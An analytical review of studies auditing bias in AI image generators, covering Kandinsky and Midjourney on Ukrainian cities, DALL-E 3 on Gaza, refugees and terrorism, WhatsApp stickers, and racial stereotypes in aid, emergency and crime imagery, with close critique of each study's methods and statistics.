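Ruins were the most common element in both Kandinsky's and Midjourney's images. In Kandinsky's, they made up more than 70 percent of all coded elements, followed by religious symbols, usually Orthodox churches. In Midjourney's, combat such as shelling and missile strikes came second and living people third. Midjourney's images also had more tanks, helicopters, guns and body armour than Kandinsky's. Because the 70 percent is a share of elements, it can't be compared with the 35.5 percent of images that Laba and colleagues found were set in scenes of destruction.

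Unlike that study, this one has a code for dead people. The few it found were all in images Kandinsky generated from prompts about Russian occupation, although Kandinsky had refused to depict a Russian attack. Midjourney refused no prompts, but none of its images showed dead people. The study had no separate code for the wounded, but the researchers report that graphic images were generally absent from both sets.

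Living people were scarce too, especially in Kandinsky's pictures, where they appeared only in scenes of occupation and liberation. Makhortykh and Bareikytė argue that this leaves both the victims and the perpetrators of the violence largely invisible. This is a fair description of the pictures, but it is weaker evidence about the generators, because the prompts asked for a photo of a city, which can easily have no people in it. Laba and colleagues used prompts that asked for scenes, presidents and the resilience of a people, and 78 percent of their images included someone. Prompts such as "residents of Mariupol under Russian occupation" would show whether the generators leave people out even when asked for them.

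### An intact Mariupol

Russian forces destroyed much of Mariupol in 2022 before they occupied it. When the prompt described Mariupol or Popasna, another ruined city, as occupied by Russia, Midjourney showed no destruction and mainly produced attractive cities with Orthodox churches. By any factual standard, this is a serious bias in how the cities are presented. It happens to suit the Russian government, which wants the world to see Mariupol as a thriving Russian city.

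Probably no one at Midjourney intended this, and the wording of the prompts is a likelier cause. Prompts with "attack" produced combat, prompts with "NATO" produced military machines, and prompts that paired "Russia" with a city and no attack produced churches. The generator seems to have responded to these words more than to what happened in each city. A picture of churches and intact streets would be roughly accurate for Melitopol, which Russia occupied without destroying. Researchers could check this explanation by replacing Mariupol with an invented city name. If the churches and intact streets remained, the picture would depend little on what the model had learned about Mariupol.

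Midjourney also added snow-capped mountains to cities in southern Ukraine, where there are none, which again suggests that it had little information about those cities.

Kandinsky's greater share of ruins doesn't fit well with the idea that a Russian generator shows the war as Russia wants it shown. This may be because Sber controls the filter more tightly than it controls what the model learned. Dubow found that the Russian systems were only slightly more likely to show a Russian interpretation of contentious events than a Western one, and attributed this to the many pictures with English captions in their training data. A Russian filter on top of a model trained largely on the international web could explain why Makhortykh and Bareikytė found that the refusals protect Russia even though the pictures often don't.

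### Seen from a drone

Most of the pictures show the city from above, as if from a drone. Kandinsky used this viewpoint almost exclusively. Midjourney also used it most often, but more than 30 percent of its pictures showed the city from street level. The researchers suggest that drone footage of the war may have entered the training data. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why Midjourney showed Russian occupation mostly from above and the fictional NATO occupation often from the ground.

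The aerial viewpoint partly explains the lack of people. If a picture is 1,024 pixels wide and covers 500 metres of city, a person half a metre across takes up one pixel. A generator that tends to produce aerial views will therefore leave out people, wounded or not, even without a rule against showing them.

The systems differed more in lighting. Kandinsky's pictures were mostly overcast and grey, while Midjourney's had brighter light and richer colours. Within Midjourney's pictures, cities "liberated by Russia" tended to be sunny and cities "liberated by NATO" gloomy. Makhortykh and Bareikytė connect Kandinsky's greyness with an old stereotype of Eastern Europe as backward. But grey also suits a bombed city, and it may just be Kandinsky's usual style. Pictures of peaceful cities elsewhere, made from prompts with the same opening words, would help separate these explanations.

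### Small groups and old versions

The comparisons between groups of cities are the least reliable part of the study. The little-affected group has only five cities, so it has only five prompts for each combination of event and actor. The paper doesn't give the total number of images, but with one image per prompt, if the true share were 40 percent, the measured share would typically be off by about 22 points. The researchers caution that random variation makes these differences hard to generalise. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* makes the same point about audits in general, and used 8,700 images to study how three generators depict politicians. Kandinsky's refusal of all 41 prompts about Russian attacks is a much more reliable result, because it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

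The study also reports no score for agreement between coders, and it did not code the sex, age or other demographic traits of the few people shown. Its data therefore don't show whether Kandinsky's soldiers and civilians are male as often as those generated by Western systems.

Both generators have changed since the audit. TechPlugged's *Sber presents a new version of Kandinsky* reported that Sber announced Kandinsky 3.1 a year after version 2.1, which puts the announcement shortly after the audit. By October 2025 Sber had released a model that could write Cyrillic text on surfaces, according to www1.ru's *Now speaks Russian* (2025). The 51 percent figure is Kandinsky's rate in early 2024 and can't be taken as its current rate.

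Newer tests of how models handle censored subjects mostly concern China, and few involve generated pictures. In July 2024, the Chinese video generator Kling refused prompts such as "Democracy in China", according to Digital Trends. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) instead studied how models describe existing pictures, using 200 images on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. An audit of image generators could easily miss the shift from refusal to reframing that the title describes. If a later Kandinsky accepted every prompt about a Russian attack but drew an undamaged city, its refusal rate would fall to zero even though its pictures still left out the attack.

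*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of text models, offers a way to tell political censorship from general caution. It compares how often a model complies with requests about 50 factually grounded claims critical of China and about other political claims. Ten of 19 models showed a drop of less than 10 points on the China claims, while the results for two Chinese developers partly reflected censorship. An equivalent test of Kandinsky would request images of Russian attacks on Ukrainian cities and of attacks by other armies in other wars, in both Russian and English. If Kandinsky drew an American attack on Baghdad but refused to draw a Russian attack on Kharkiv, a general rule against violence could not explain the refusal.

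## Victims and fighters in images of Gaza, refugees and terrorism

In pictures of terrorism and the Gaza war, DALL-E 3 tends to show men as soldiers, aggressors and protectors, and women as refugees, hostages or distressed civilians. Elhosary (2025) found this pattern in *Pixels of Prejudice*, a study of 1,200 images on seven news topics. When the prompt didn't specify gender, men made up 74.6 percent of the people shown.

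The audits of Ukrainian war images included little about women beyond the finding that most of the soldiers were men. Even a generator that produced equal numbers of women and men could show every fighter as a man and every victim as a woman, which would also leave out male civilians.

### Seventy planned prompts and 230 reactions

Elhosary chose the topics for their news value: poverty, migration and refugees, social movements, global health, economic instability, terrorism, and the Gaza war. Each topic had five neutral prompts, such as "terrorist" or "Gazan refugees", and five framed prompts that described a scene, such as "Israeli hostages being held by Hamas militants". Over nearly a week in 2024, DALL-E 3 made four images for each prompt. Elhosary told the model to draw individuals, so the study can't show how often it would otherwise leave people out of a war scene.

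Elhosary wrote the other 230 prompts, called counter-prompts, after seeing the earlier images, either to correct a stereotype or to see how far it extended. Coders recorded each person's apparent gender, age and ethnicity, along with the setting, cultural symbols, emotional framing, and whether people were acting or being acted upon. They ignored any trait the prompt specified.

### Who acts and who suffers

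| Topic | Prompts | Men | Women | Share of men | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza war | 35 | 108 | 52 | 67.5% | 12 | 94 |
| Migration and refugees | 49 | 92 | 36 | 71.9% | 5 | 149 |
| Terrorism | 36 | 84 | 16 | 84.0% | 64 | 36 |
| All seven topics | 300 | 624 | 212 | 74.6% | 460 | 572 |

The table has no column for active men or passive women because Elhosary didn't publish those figures. The claim about soldiers and victims comes from a thematic reading of the images, and the counts for migration images contradict it. Elhosary writes that these images mostly showed young men in active roles and women in passive ones, but the coders marked only 5 of the 154 as active, so nearly all the men must have been passive too.

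The best evidence that DALL-E 3 draws men and women in different roles comes from two prompts about refugees in a boat. When Elhosary asked for refugee women fleeing in a small boat, DALL-E 3 drew the women sitting still and added men to row. When the prompt asked for men, it drew them steering the boat themselves. The comparison is clean because only the sex of the refugees changes, but it is a single pair of prompts.

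How inaccurate the gender roles are depends on who is fighting. Hamas's fighters are men, so a male "Hamas militant" is accurate. Israel conscripts women, so an all-male Israeli army is less accurate. Hamas took both men and women hostage on 7 October 2023, so showing a female hostage is an error only if male hostages hardly ever appear. Elhosary doesn't give the figures for individual prompts needed to settle this.

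Nationality also affected how the fighters looked. The images showed Israeli forces with advanced weapons, while Hamas figures were often masked and less assertive. Elhosary calls the Hamas images dehumanising, though masks are common in real pictures of Hamas fighters.

### Syrian and Ukrainian refugees, Arab and Western "terrorists"

For the prompt "Syrian refugee crisis", DALL-E 3 drew a shaggy man holding his child in a dusty place. For "Ukrainian refugee crisis", it drew a mother in a clean, orderly scene with few signs of suffering. Elhosary argues that such images increase sympathy for Western refugees and encourage hostility to other refugees.

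Some of the contrast is accurate. Ukraine has barred most men of fighting age from leaving, so a mother is a typical Ukrainian refugee. Many Ukrainians found housing in European cities, while many Syrians spent years in camps. These facts don't explain why the Syrian looks unkempt. It is also unclear which picture would arouse more sympathy, because viewers might feel more for someone who is visibly suffering. The pair also doesn't fit the rule that women are the victims, because the woman seems to have suffered less.

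The prompts about terrorism produced a starker contrast. According to Elhosary, the attackers were almost always Arab or Middle Eastern, and the images showed them with aggressive expressions, attacking Western places. Prompts for Western terrorists produced Western-looking people who seemed less threatening, but some of these images still included a black-and-white keffiyeh, a scarf associated with Palestinians. Arab, Asian and African armed groups appeared in the countryside with outdated weapons, while Western groups appeared well equipped in high-tech surroundings.

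Elhosary's counts can't confirm the "almost always" because they don't separate attackers from victims. For terrorism, they include 16 images of Western people and 16 of Arabs. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) provides better support, using more than 50 images per topic made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, a newer open model. With both models, over 90 percent of the images for prompts about terrorists showed Middle Eastern people.

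The stereotype is therefore not unique to OpenAI. The training pictures are a likely source, since Girrbach and colleagues found Middle Eastern people overrepresented in web pictures with crime words in their captions. There is no agreed list of the world's terrorists to compare against, but several of the deadliest armed groups of recent years operate in West Africa and South Asia, so a share above 90 percent is hard to defend however terrorists are counted.

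### Five kinds of bias

Elhosary sorted the patterns into five categories.

| Category | Pattern | Example | Kind of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Gaze | Western people by default, but poverty, terrorism and flight as non-Western problems | Refugees and immigrants appear as Arabs | Representational |
| Cultural Myopia | Old-fashioned symbols stand for non-Western cultures | Middle Eastern women always wear veils | Presentational |
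| Masculine Primacy/Female Subordination | Men appear more often and take charge | Men lead a protest while women hold signs in the background | Both |
| Youth Default | Young adults fill most roles | Old people appear mainly as refugees or the poor | Mostly representational |
| Aesthetic Hierarchy | Slim, light-skinned people dominate, and good qualities go with good looks | "Resilient" displaced people look younger and better groomed | Both |

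The categories were derived from the same images that illustrate them, so they need testing on other images. Alsudais (2025) provides such a test for Cultural Myopia in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*. He prompted DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for people of 206 nationalities doing five everyday things, such as cooking or jogging. Of the 2,060 images, 28.4 percent showed someone in traditional dress, but the figure was 70.4 percent for the Middle East and North Africa. The newer Google model did only slightly better than DALL-E 3, with traditional dress in 26 percent of its images compared with 31 percent.

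Prompt rewriting seems to be part of the cause. When Alsudais asked for an image of a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, OpenAI's software added to the prompt that they were wearing traditional Saudi attire. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3 percent of the rewritten prompts for images with such clothing and 16.6 percent of the others.

Traditional dress in an image isn't always a mistake, since many Saudi men wear a thobe every day and most women in Gaza cover their hair. Mistakes are clearer in the images of football and jogging, 15.9 percent of which showed someone in clothes unsuited to the activity, such as robes or a business suit.

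Alsudais also had to drop South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar because OpenAI's system would not generate images for them. All three have had recent civil wars. The blocked requests were for people cooking and drinking coffee, though the filter presumably exists to stop violent pictures.

### Correcting the pictures by changing the prompt

Elhosary found that three ways of rewording a prompt helped. The first was to add detail. Of the shopper prompts, the one for "frustrated Middle Eastern shoppers in casual attire" looking at empty shelves gave the most accurate result, and "in casual attire" helped remove the cultural symbols. The second was to ask explicitly for diversity, though the resulting diversity could be superficial. A request for a diverse group of evacuees after a bombing in a rural area produced a group that was African except for two Western-looking people. The third was to add a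 positive word. "Resilient" made an African refugee in a boat look determined instead of desperate, while "happy" tended to produce implausibly cheerful images.

Elhosary needed several attempts to get Arab protesters without a red-and-white keffiyeh, and couldn't remove the gun from pictures of hostages despite repeated attempts. At best, the gun pointed downward. Image generators often handle negation badly, because a prompt for "no guns" still contains the word "guns". A hostage also implies a captor, so the gun may be less a bias than a plausible part of the scene.

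The study can't show how well the three methods work. Elhosary kept changing the prompt until the picture looked right, which will eventually happen by chance. If one picture in five had no keffiyeh whatever the wording, five attempts would produce at least one such picture about two-thirds of the time. Elhosary acknowledges that the design didn't allow a systematic comparison between counter-prompts and neutral prompts. A fair test would fix both wordings in advance and run each one, say, 50 times.

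Some biases took four or five counter-prompts to remove, and the reworded prompts often introduced new, subtler biases. For a journalist on a deadline, who first has to notice the bias, the number of attempts may matter more than the method.

### How much evidence 1,200 images provide

Elhosary used a chi-square test to check whether the surplus of men could be due to chance. The test compares the observed counts with the counts expected if the 836 people were evenly split, with 418 of each sex.

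χ² = (624 − 418)² / 418 + (212 − 418)² / 418 = 203

If men and women were equally likely and the 836 observations were independent, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The value of 203 is far above that, but it overstates the evidence if images from the same prompt resemble each other. Elhosary reports that the four images for each prompt were nearly identical, showing the same kind of person in the same composition. The counts of men and women in all seven topics are multiples of four, which supports this. Counting each set of four once leaves 156 men and 53 women.

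χ² = (156 − 104.5)² / 104.5 + (53 − 104.5)² / 104.5 = 51

The surplus of men is still far too large to be due to chance. The margin of error around 74.6 percent doubles from about 3 points to about 6. Even if the study had only 35 independent observations, one for each neutral prompt, the same proportions would give a value of 8.5.

A more serious problem is that Elhosary wrote many of the prompts in response to earlier images. For one topic, Elhosary began with "poor person", got men, tried "poor Western person" and "poor resilient Western person", got men again, and then asked for a woman. The first three prompts left gender open, so they all count toward the 74.6 percent, but the request for a woman doesn't. A subject that kept producing men could therefore be counted several times, while one that produced women straight away might be counted only once. Only 70 prompts existed before Elhosary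 saw any images, so more than half of the sets in the gender count must come from follow-ups. The true default could well be lower than 74.6 percent. Reporting the 35 neutral prompts separately would have avoided this problem.

The Gaza figures also contain an error or follow an unexplained rule. The 35 prompts produced 140 images, but the table counts 108 men and 52 women, a total of 160. Perhaps coders counted an image twice if it showed both sexes. If so, the two groups overlap, and the chi-square test doesn't strictly apply.

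The benchmark for ethnicity is that Western, Arab, Black and Asian people should each make up a quarter of the images. There is no good reason to use it, since Asia has more than half of the world's population and a quarter would be a strange target for pictures of the Gaza war. Arabs made up 26.2 percent of the images, which almost exactly meets this benchmark. The benchmark for age is even odder, because it is an even split between elderly people and everyone younger, which no country has. The images showed 56 elderly people and 720 youths and adults.

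All 128 images of Arabs are about the Gaza war, refugees or terrorism. When prompts left ethnicity open, DALL-E 3 drew no Arab doctors, shoppers, business people or protesters. The prompts explain some of this, since any picture of Gazans should show Arabs. But a user who asked DALL-E 3 for news images on all seven topics would still have seen Arabs only in images about these three.

### Mothers and babies that the captions asked for

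Elhosary's coders recorded no children in the Gaza images unless a prompt specified them, although children make up nearly half of Gaza's population. In *Visualizing conflict*, a study of the same war, Theodosiou, Papa and Markou (2026) seem to find the opposite. They report that DALL-E and DeepAI, another online generator, emphasised mothers, children and ruins. The images left out the main political actors, including Israeli soldiers and Hamas fighters, and only rubble, fire and smoke showed that anyone had attacked.

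Most of the difference comes from the prompts. Theodosiou and colleagues took 28 captions from news photographs published in The Guardian and Al Jazeera between October 2023 and January 2024, and gave each one to both generators. The two DALL-E pictures of mothers came from captions about "an injured woman" carrying a baby and a woman who escaped a hospital attack with her children. The pictures of babies came from two captions about premature babies. All four images show what their captions described, so they are poor evidence of a bias towards mothers and children.

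The captions behind the analysed images may also explain the missing fighters, since none has a soldier, a militant or a politician as its subject. Several mention Israeli strikes or raids, but photographs with such captions usually show the damage. Only a caption about rockets fired from Gaza City could clearly have been illustrated with a fighter. Theodosiou and colleagues suggest that the training data contain many humanitarian images and that moderation discourages pictures of identifiable political figures. Both explanations are plausible, but the study can't test either. Elhosary got soldiers and militants from DALL-E 3 by asking for them.

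One caption gives better evidence of sanitising. The woman who escaped from the hospital said that she "had to step over mutilated and burned body parts". For this prompt, DALL-E drew a mother running with her children in a ray of light. The researchers describe her movement, her gaze and the destruction around her, but mention no bodies. DALL-E seems to have left out death that the prompt explicitly described, whereas most prompts in the Ukraine audits never mentioned casualties.

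The abstract refers to 28 generated images, but the researchers used 28 captions in each of two generators, producing 56. They then had 178 Cypriot journalism students rate these and the original photographs for realism, aesthetics and impact, and analysed the ten best-rated images from each generator. This selection probably favoured emotionally moving images over dull, confusing or visibly flawed ones.

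Twenty hand-picked images can show that a pattern exists and what it looks like in detail, but not how common it is. Even if the ten DALL-E images were a random sample, finding two mothers among them would be compatible with a true share of about 3 to 56 percent. Finding no fighters in 20 random images would still allow a true share of up to about 14 percent. The 20 images also came from only 15 captions, since five captions produced a selected image from each generator.

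Theodosiou and colleagues also interpret details that could have other explanations. They take a figure looking to the right as looking to the future, but this convention probably depends on left-to-right writing, and Arabic is written from right to left. They also argue that DALL-E's muted colours encourage empathy while DeepAI's stronger contrasts encourage critical thought. The students had rated each picture's impact, but the researchers used the ratings to select images, not to test this claim.

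The researchers read most of the civilians as Palestinian because of their thobes and hijabs. However, two of the 20 images were generated from a caption about a woman walking past the site of a rocket strike in Tel Aviv. If those images showed her in a hijab, the generators turned an Israeli victim into a Palestinian one. That would be a more interesting finding than the lack of soldiers. The researchers mention that some figures wore Western clothes, and she may have been one of them.

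Each generated image in the study had a real photograph with the same caption, which is close to the matched comparison that Makhortykh and Bareikytė's audit and the other Ukraine audits lacked. Coding all 84 pictures for soldiers, wounds and bodies would show what the generators left out.

### A tent camp with nobody in it

The best-known AI image of the Gaza war, "All Eyes on Rafah", is an aerial view of a vast tent camp in front of snow-capped mountains, with tents in the middle spelling out the slogan. It shows no victims or fighters. It began to spread on 27 May 2024, the day after an Israeli air strike and a fire killed dozens of people at a camp for displaced Palestinians in Rafah, according to DW's *All eyes on Rafah* (2024). Within days, Instagram users had shared it more than 47 million times.

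Critics called the picture sanitised because it shows no blood, bodies or real place. In *All Eyes on Rafah*, Oscar and Fahd compare it with drone photography, which shows the whole scene from above but leaves out people. Midjourney's images of Ukrainian cities had the same viewpoint, and some also had misplaced mountains.

However, the image is older than the strike. A Malaysian AI enthusiast posted a version in a Facebook group on 14 February 2024, according to 404 Media's *Viral ‘All Eyes on Rafah’ Image Came From Facebook Group*. Unlike the viral image, that version had a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. The generator can't have left out the victims of an attack that happened three months later, so the charge of sanitising applies to the people who chose this picture in May, when photographs from the camp were available.

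Instagram's rules and tools influenced that choice. Paul Reilly of the University of Glasgow points out in the BBC's *All Eyes on Rafah* that a picture without graphic content is unlikely to be removed, and Instagram's "Add Yours" feature let people reshare it with a couple of clicks. Social media filters regularly hid real pictures of death and suffering in Gaza, according to 404 Media's *All Eyes on Rafah’s Virality Creates Market for AI Spam About Palestine*. Filters like these would also hide the most accurate pictures from an AI generator that could depict war realistically.

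Oscar and Fahd defend the image as a symbol, like the raised fist of the anti-apartheid movement, provided that people also share real photographs. Their defence is reasonable for an image used as a slogan. It is weaker for AI images that look like evidence, such as the pictures of Gazan children sleeping in mud, which *The AI Dilemma* (Jumbert, 2024) describes as probably AI-made.

An opposing AI image did use a fighter and a victim. It showed a gunman standing in front of a baby, with the text "Where were your eyes on October 7?" Users shared it about half a million times, roughly a hundredth of the total for the tents. The two images also differed in their politics, timing and celebrity support, and Instagram removed the second from some accounts, so the gap in shares may not reflect a preference for sanitised images. Meta, which owns Instagram, later said that some removals had been mistakes.

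Neither picture shows what a generator draws by default. People chose the prompts, picked the results and edited at least one of them.

### Guns for "Palestine", none for "Israel army"

WhatsApp's sticker generator, which makes small cartoons from a prompt, gave clearer evidence of a default. In early November 2023, The Guardian found that the prompt "Muslim boy Palestine" returned four pictures of children, one holding a rifle resembling an AK-47, according to NDTV's *WhatsApp's AI Shows Palestinian Children With Guns And Israelis With Books*. "Palestine" returned a picture of a hand holding a gun, while "Israeli boy" returned pictures of boys playing football and reading.

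The prompt closest to the first is "Jewish boy Israeli", which also names a religion and a nationality. It produced two boys with Star of David necklaces, one of them reading, and no weapons. Four pictures, one of which shows an armed child, are a small sample, but several users got the same result, and a boy with a rifle is a serious error for a prompt that mentions neither war nor weapons.

The prompts "Israel army" and "Israeli defence forces" produced soldiers smiling and praying, without guns, even though the same generator had shown a Palestinian child as armed. A year later, DALL-E 3 showed Israeli forces with advanced weapons, although some of Elhosary's prompts asked for combat.

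Meta, which owns WhatsApp, replied that its models, like all generative AI, could return "inaccurate or inappropriate outputs" and that it would keep improving them. Its employees had already reported the problem internally. Arab News' *WhatsApp’s sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including ‘Palestine’* (2023) quotes the Meta spokesperson Kevin McAlister as saying that the company was addressing the issue. None of this explains the cause. In *WhatsApp AI Sticker Generator Produces Biased, Harmful Images for Palestinian Prompts* (2023), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a public record of AI failures, classed the case as an incident that had caused harm.

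A safety filter triggered by military words may have removed the guns from images for "Israel army" but not from those for "Palestine", which sounds harmless. The guns in the "Palestine" images would then have come from the training pictures. The prompt "Palestinian fighters" would have been a useful test, because such a filter should have removed the guns there too. If guns had still appeared, the filter could not explain why the Israeli soldiers had none.

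## Race in images of poverty, aid and crime

In pictures of humanitarian aid, image generators tend to assign the roles of helper and sufferer by race. In 2023, three researchers used prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children" to generate more than 350 images with Midjourney 5.1. The children were almost always Black, and 22 of the images showed white doctors, according to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white kids* (2023).

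Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens published the test in *The Lancet Global Health* under the title *Reflections before the storm*. They wanted to invert two clichés of charity photography: the suffering Black child and the white saviour, a doctor or volunteer who rescues Africans. Alenichev said the test was not a rigorous study. The team changed the wording of their prompts as they went, for example by naming food, vaccines or medicine to make the request more specific.

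Midjourney made the doctors white in only 22 images, about 6 percent of the total. In most of the others, the doctors were Black, as requested, but so were the children. The stereotype of the suffering Black child was therefore more persistent than that of the white saviour. Prompts for traditional African healers produced white helpers more often, with 25 of 152 images showing white men in beads and bold prints. One of these prompts also produced the experiment's only picture of a Black person caring for a white child, who was shirtless and wore several bead necklaces.

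### Why an explicit prompt is better evidence

The team also asked for an "HIV patient receiving care", without specifying race, and 148 of the 150 patients were Black. About two-thirds of people with HIV live in Africa, so an accurate set of images would also show a large majority of Black patients. Images made from a prompt for white children can be judged without population data, because all the children should be white.

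The researchers also found that Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but not together. The cause therefore can't be that it had never learned to draw one of the groups.

This is strong evidence of an error but weaker evidence about its cause. Image generators often attach an adjective to the wrong person, so Midjourney may have applied "Black African" to everyone in the picture. The word "African" also suggests a place where most children are Black. If Midjourney nearly always got the reverse prompt right, "white doctors providing care for Black African children", general confusion about adjectives could not explain the result. A prompt about a Black African chess teacher with white pupils would show whether the problem is specific to medicine and aid.

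The Ethox Centre, an ethics research centre in Oxford, wrote that Midjourney proved incapable of avoiding existing prejudice, though "incapable" may be too strong, since one user got different results by adding pictures to his prompt. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for an "elegant African man on the runway" and got tattered, poor-looking people. After he added about 40 pictures of his parents, fashion shows and elegant Black people, some of which he had edited, Midjourney produced older Africans striding down a catwalk in sumptuous fabrics.

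Axbom's *Generative AI can not generate its way out of prejudice* describes similar problems in an informal repeat of the Midjourney test, using a free web version of Stable Diffusion.

### Volunteers, elephants and newer systems

The white saviour also appears when a prompt doesn't mention race. Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, show pictures that Midjourney 5.1 made for "doctors help children in Africa". One shows a white saviour, and another shows an elephant supervising the children in the doctor's place. The researchers trace such pictures to decades of films, tourist advertising and charity photographs. Their examples include a Delta Air Lines tweet that used a giraffe to represent Ghana, which has no giraffes.

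They argue that correcting datasets and algorithms is only a short-term fix, because the real photographs and the history behind them remain. They may be right about the culture, but Afegbua's catwalk pictures show that a technical measure can change the output a good deal. However, his method requires a user who notices the problem and has 40 suitable photographs.

The default persisted in a much newer system, Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. In December 2025, The Guardian reported that it almost always drew a white woman surrounded by Black children when asked for a volunteer helping children in Africa. Google replied that some prompts can challenge the tool's guardrails and that it would keep improving its safeguards. Google DeepMind says on the product page that it tests the model for "representation", but gives no results there. Google already knew that race in its images was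 a sensitive matter, because it had paused Gemini's images of people in 2024 after a correction for diversity went wrong.

Most people who volunteer in African countries are presumably African, so a nearly all-white result is hard to defend. Because The Guardian's prompt didn't specify the volunteer's race, the result shows that Nano Banana Pro still defaults to the stereotype, but not that it would still get the 2023 request wrong. Newer models generally follow instructions better, so that error may have become much rarer even though the default stayed the same.

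Other recent work has also found images that show poverty when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which people in the Global South looked for harmful outputs, used the prompt "Indian man eating with hands on a street" in its workshops. The image showed a malnourished-looking, partly unclothed man sitting in the middle of the road with food in his hand. When the organisers changed "Indian" to "African" for workshops in Nigeria and Ghana, the problem remained. They chose this example to explain what a harmful image is, so it doesn't show how often such images appear.

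In *Back to the Communities* (2025), a prompt for children engaging with technology produced pictures of children in what looked like a museum, while African children mostly appeared in schools. Participants disagreed about whether a picture set in a Congolese village was a stereotype. One from South Africa thought it reflected daily life in rural Africa, while one from Britain found the African children "very regimented". A single picture of a village school can be accurate, but it is biased to show African children in one setting and Western children in many.

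### Emergencies outside Africa

*EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on six emergencies, including a drowning, an apartment fire and a fall on a subway platform. Software coded the demographic traits of the person in danger and the nearest bystander. The table gives the shares for prompts that didn't specify these traits.

| Skin tone | Person in danger | Nearest bystander |
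|---|---|---|
| Light | 27.0% | 43.4% |
| Medium | 68.2% | 50.3% |
| Dark | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Light-skinned people were more common among the bystanders than among the people in danger, which faintly resembles the white saviour pattern. Dark-skinned people were rare in both roles, so the generators mostly left them out rather than showing them as victims.

The researchers also specified the bystander's skin tone and counted how often that person helped. Dark-skinned bystanders helped in 66.9 percent of images and light-skinned ones in 62.8 percent. If each skin tone had one prompt per emergency, each group had about 420 images, and a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. These results give no sign that generators make dark-skinned people passive. But the prompts never specified the skin tone of the person in danger, so the study didn't test the combination that Midjourney failed to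 produce, a Black helper with a white victim.

Pictures of medical staff fit the stereotype better. Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, found that leading image generators overrepresented light-skinned people among anaesthesia, pain and intensive-care staff, especially in leadership roles.

But small changes in wording can reverse the result. Sier's *What Does a Doctor Look Like?* summarises a test published in the *British Medical Journal* in which ChatGPT mostly drew doctors from ethnic minorities when the prompt mentioned the "NHS", Britain's health service, and white doctors when it mentioned the "UK". The two prompts describe largely the same workforce. The test had only eight images for each of its three groups. Six of the eight American doctors were white. BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical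 workforce statistics and may reinforce prejudice* cites figures showing that 56 percent of real American doctors are white. A generator that matched this share would draw at least six white doctors in about a quarter of eight-image sets.

### Who looks like a criminal

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), by Bianchi and colleagues, was an early large study of race and crime in generated images. According to Balestri's summary, prompts for occupations and traits produced images that amplified existing racial and gender disparities, even when the prompts named no group. Explicitly asking for the opposite of a stereotype had limited effect, as it did with the white children in Midjourney.

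Porikli and Porikli covered more kinds of prompt in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*. They generated over 16,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1 on 160 topics, and collected 8,000 images from Google's image search. Several people labelled the generated images. The table gives selected results for race.

| Prompts | Model | White | Black | Latino | Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
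| High-income roles | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| High-income roles | Flux-1 | 96% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Low-income roles | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 43% | 17% | 32% | 0% |
| Low-income roles | Flux-1 | 88% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Positive actions, such as studying | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 76% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| Positive actions, such as studying | Flux-1 | 75% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative actions, such as fighting | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50% | 45% | 3% | 1% |
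| Negative actions, such as fighting | Flux-1 | 80% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| "Terrorist" | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| "Terrorist" | Flux-1 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 67% |

In images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of people who were Black was nearly three times as high for negative actions as for positive ones. Sport may explain some of the difference, because a prompt about fighting can produce boxers. The low-income roles include farmers and janitors, and many Latinos in the United States hold those jobs, so part of the gap for Latinos may reflect the real workforce.

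Flux-1 shows almost none of these shifts, but this is only partly an improvement. It drew no Black people in either group of roles, so it could not show them more often in the worse jobs. An audit that measured only differences between good and bad roles would score Flux-1 well, even though nearly everyone it drew was white. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that several other early models also drew white people by default.

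"Terrorist" is the exception, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The text puts the share of Middle Eastern people above 90 percent for both models, while the table gives 98 percent for Stable Diffusion and 67 percent for Flux-1. Both sets of figures fit the pattern Elhosary found in DALL-E 3's pictures of terrorism, but only the table shows an improvement in the newer model, Flux-1.

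The Flux-1 figures may also rest on few images. For the ideology prompts, such as "communist" and "fascist", almost all its percentages are multiples of ten, as they would be with ten images per prompt. The Stable Diffusion figures are nearly all even numbers, as expected with 50 images per prompt. If a Flux-1 result is based on only ten images, nine white people out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 55 to almost 100 percent.

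Google's search results showed much less racial bias between positive and negative prompts than Stable Diffusion's images did. Their settings were also more varied. Stable Diffusion set 99 percent of its positive places, such as a beautiful town, in the West, compared with about 62 percent in the search results. This suggests that the model amplifies bias in its training data, although a search engine's ranking may not reflect what that data contains.

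The training data contain such associations. In the web pictures that Girrbach and colleagues analysed, the topics most closely tied to Middle Eastern men included weapons and the military. For Black women they included poverty and hunger, and for white women they included pregnancy, flowers and surfing. White and East Asian people each appeared 22 percent less often than usual alongside crime words. The researchers found a link between gender associations in the data and those in the models, but they could not show one for race because too few of the concepts they tested appeared with people who weren't white. The data are still the most likely source of the racial stereotypes, but the evidence is weaker than it is for gender.

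### Charity pictures without a photographer

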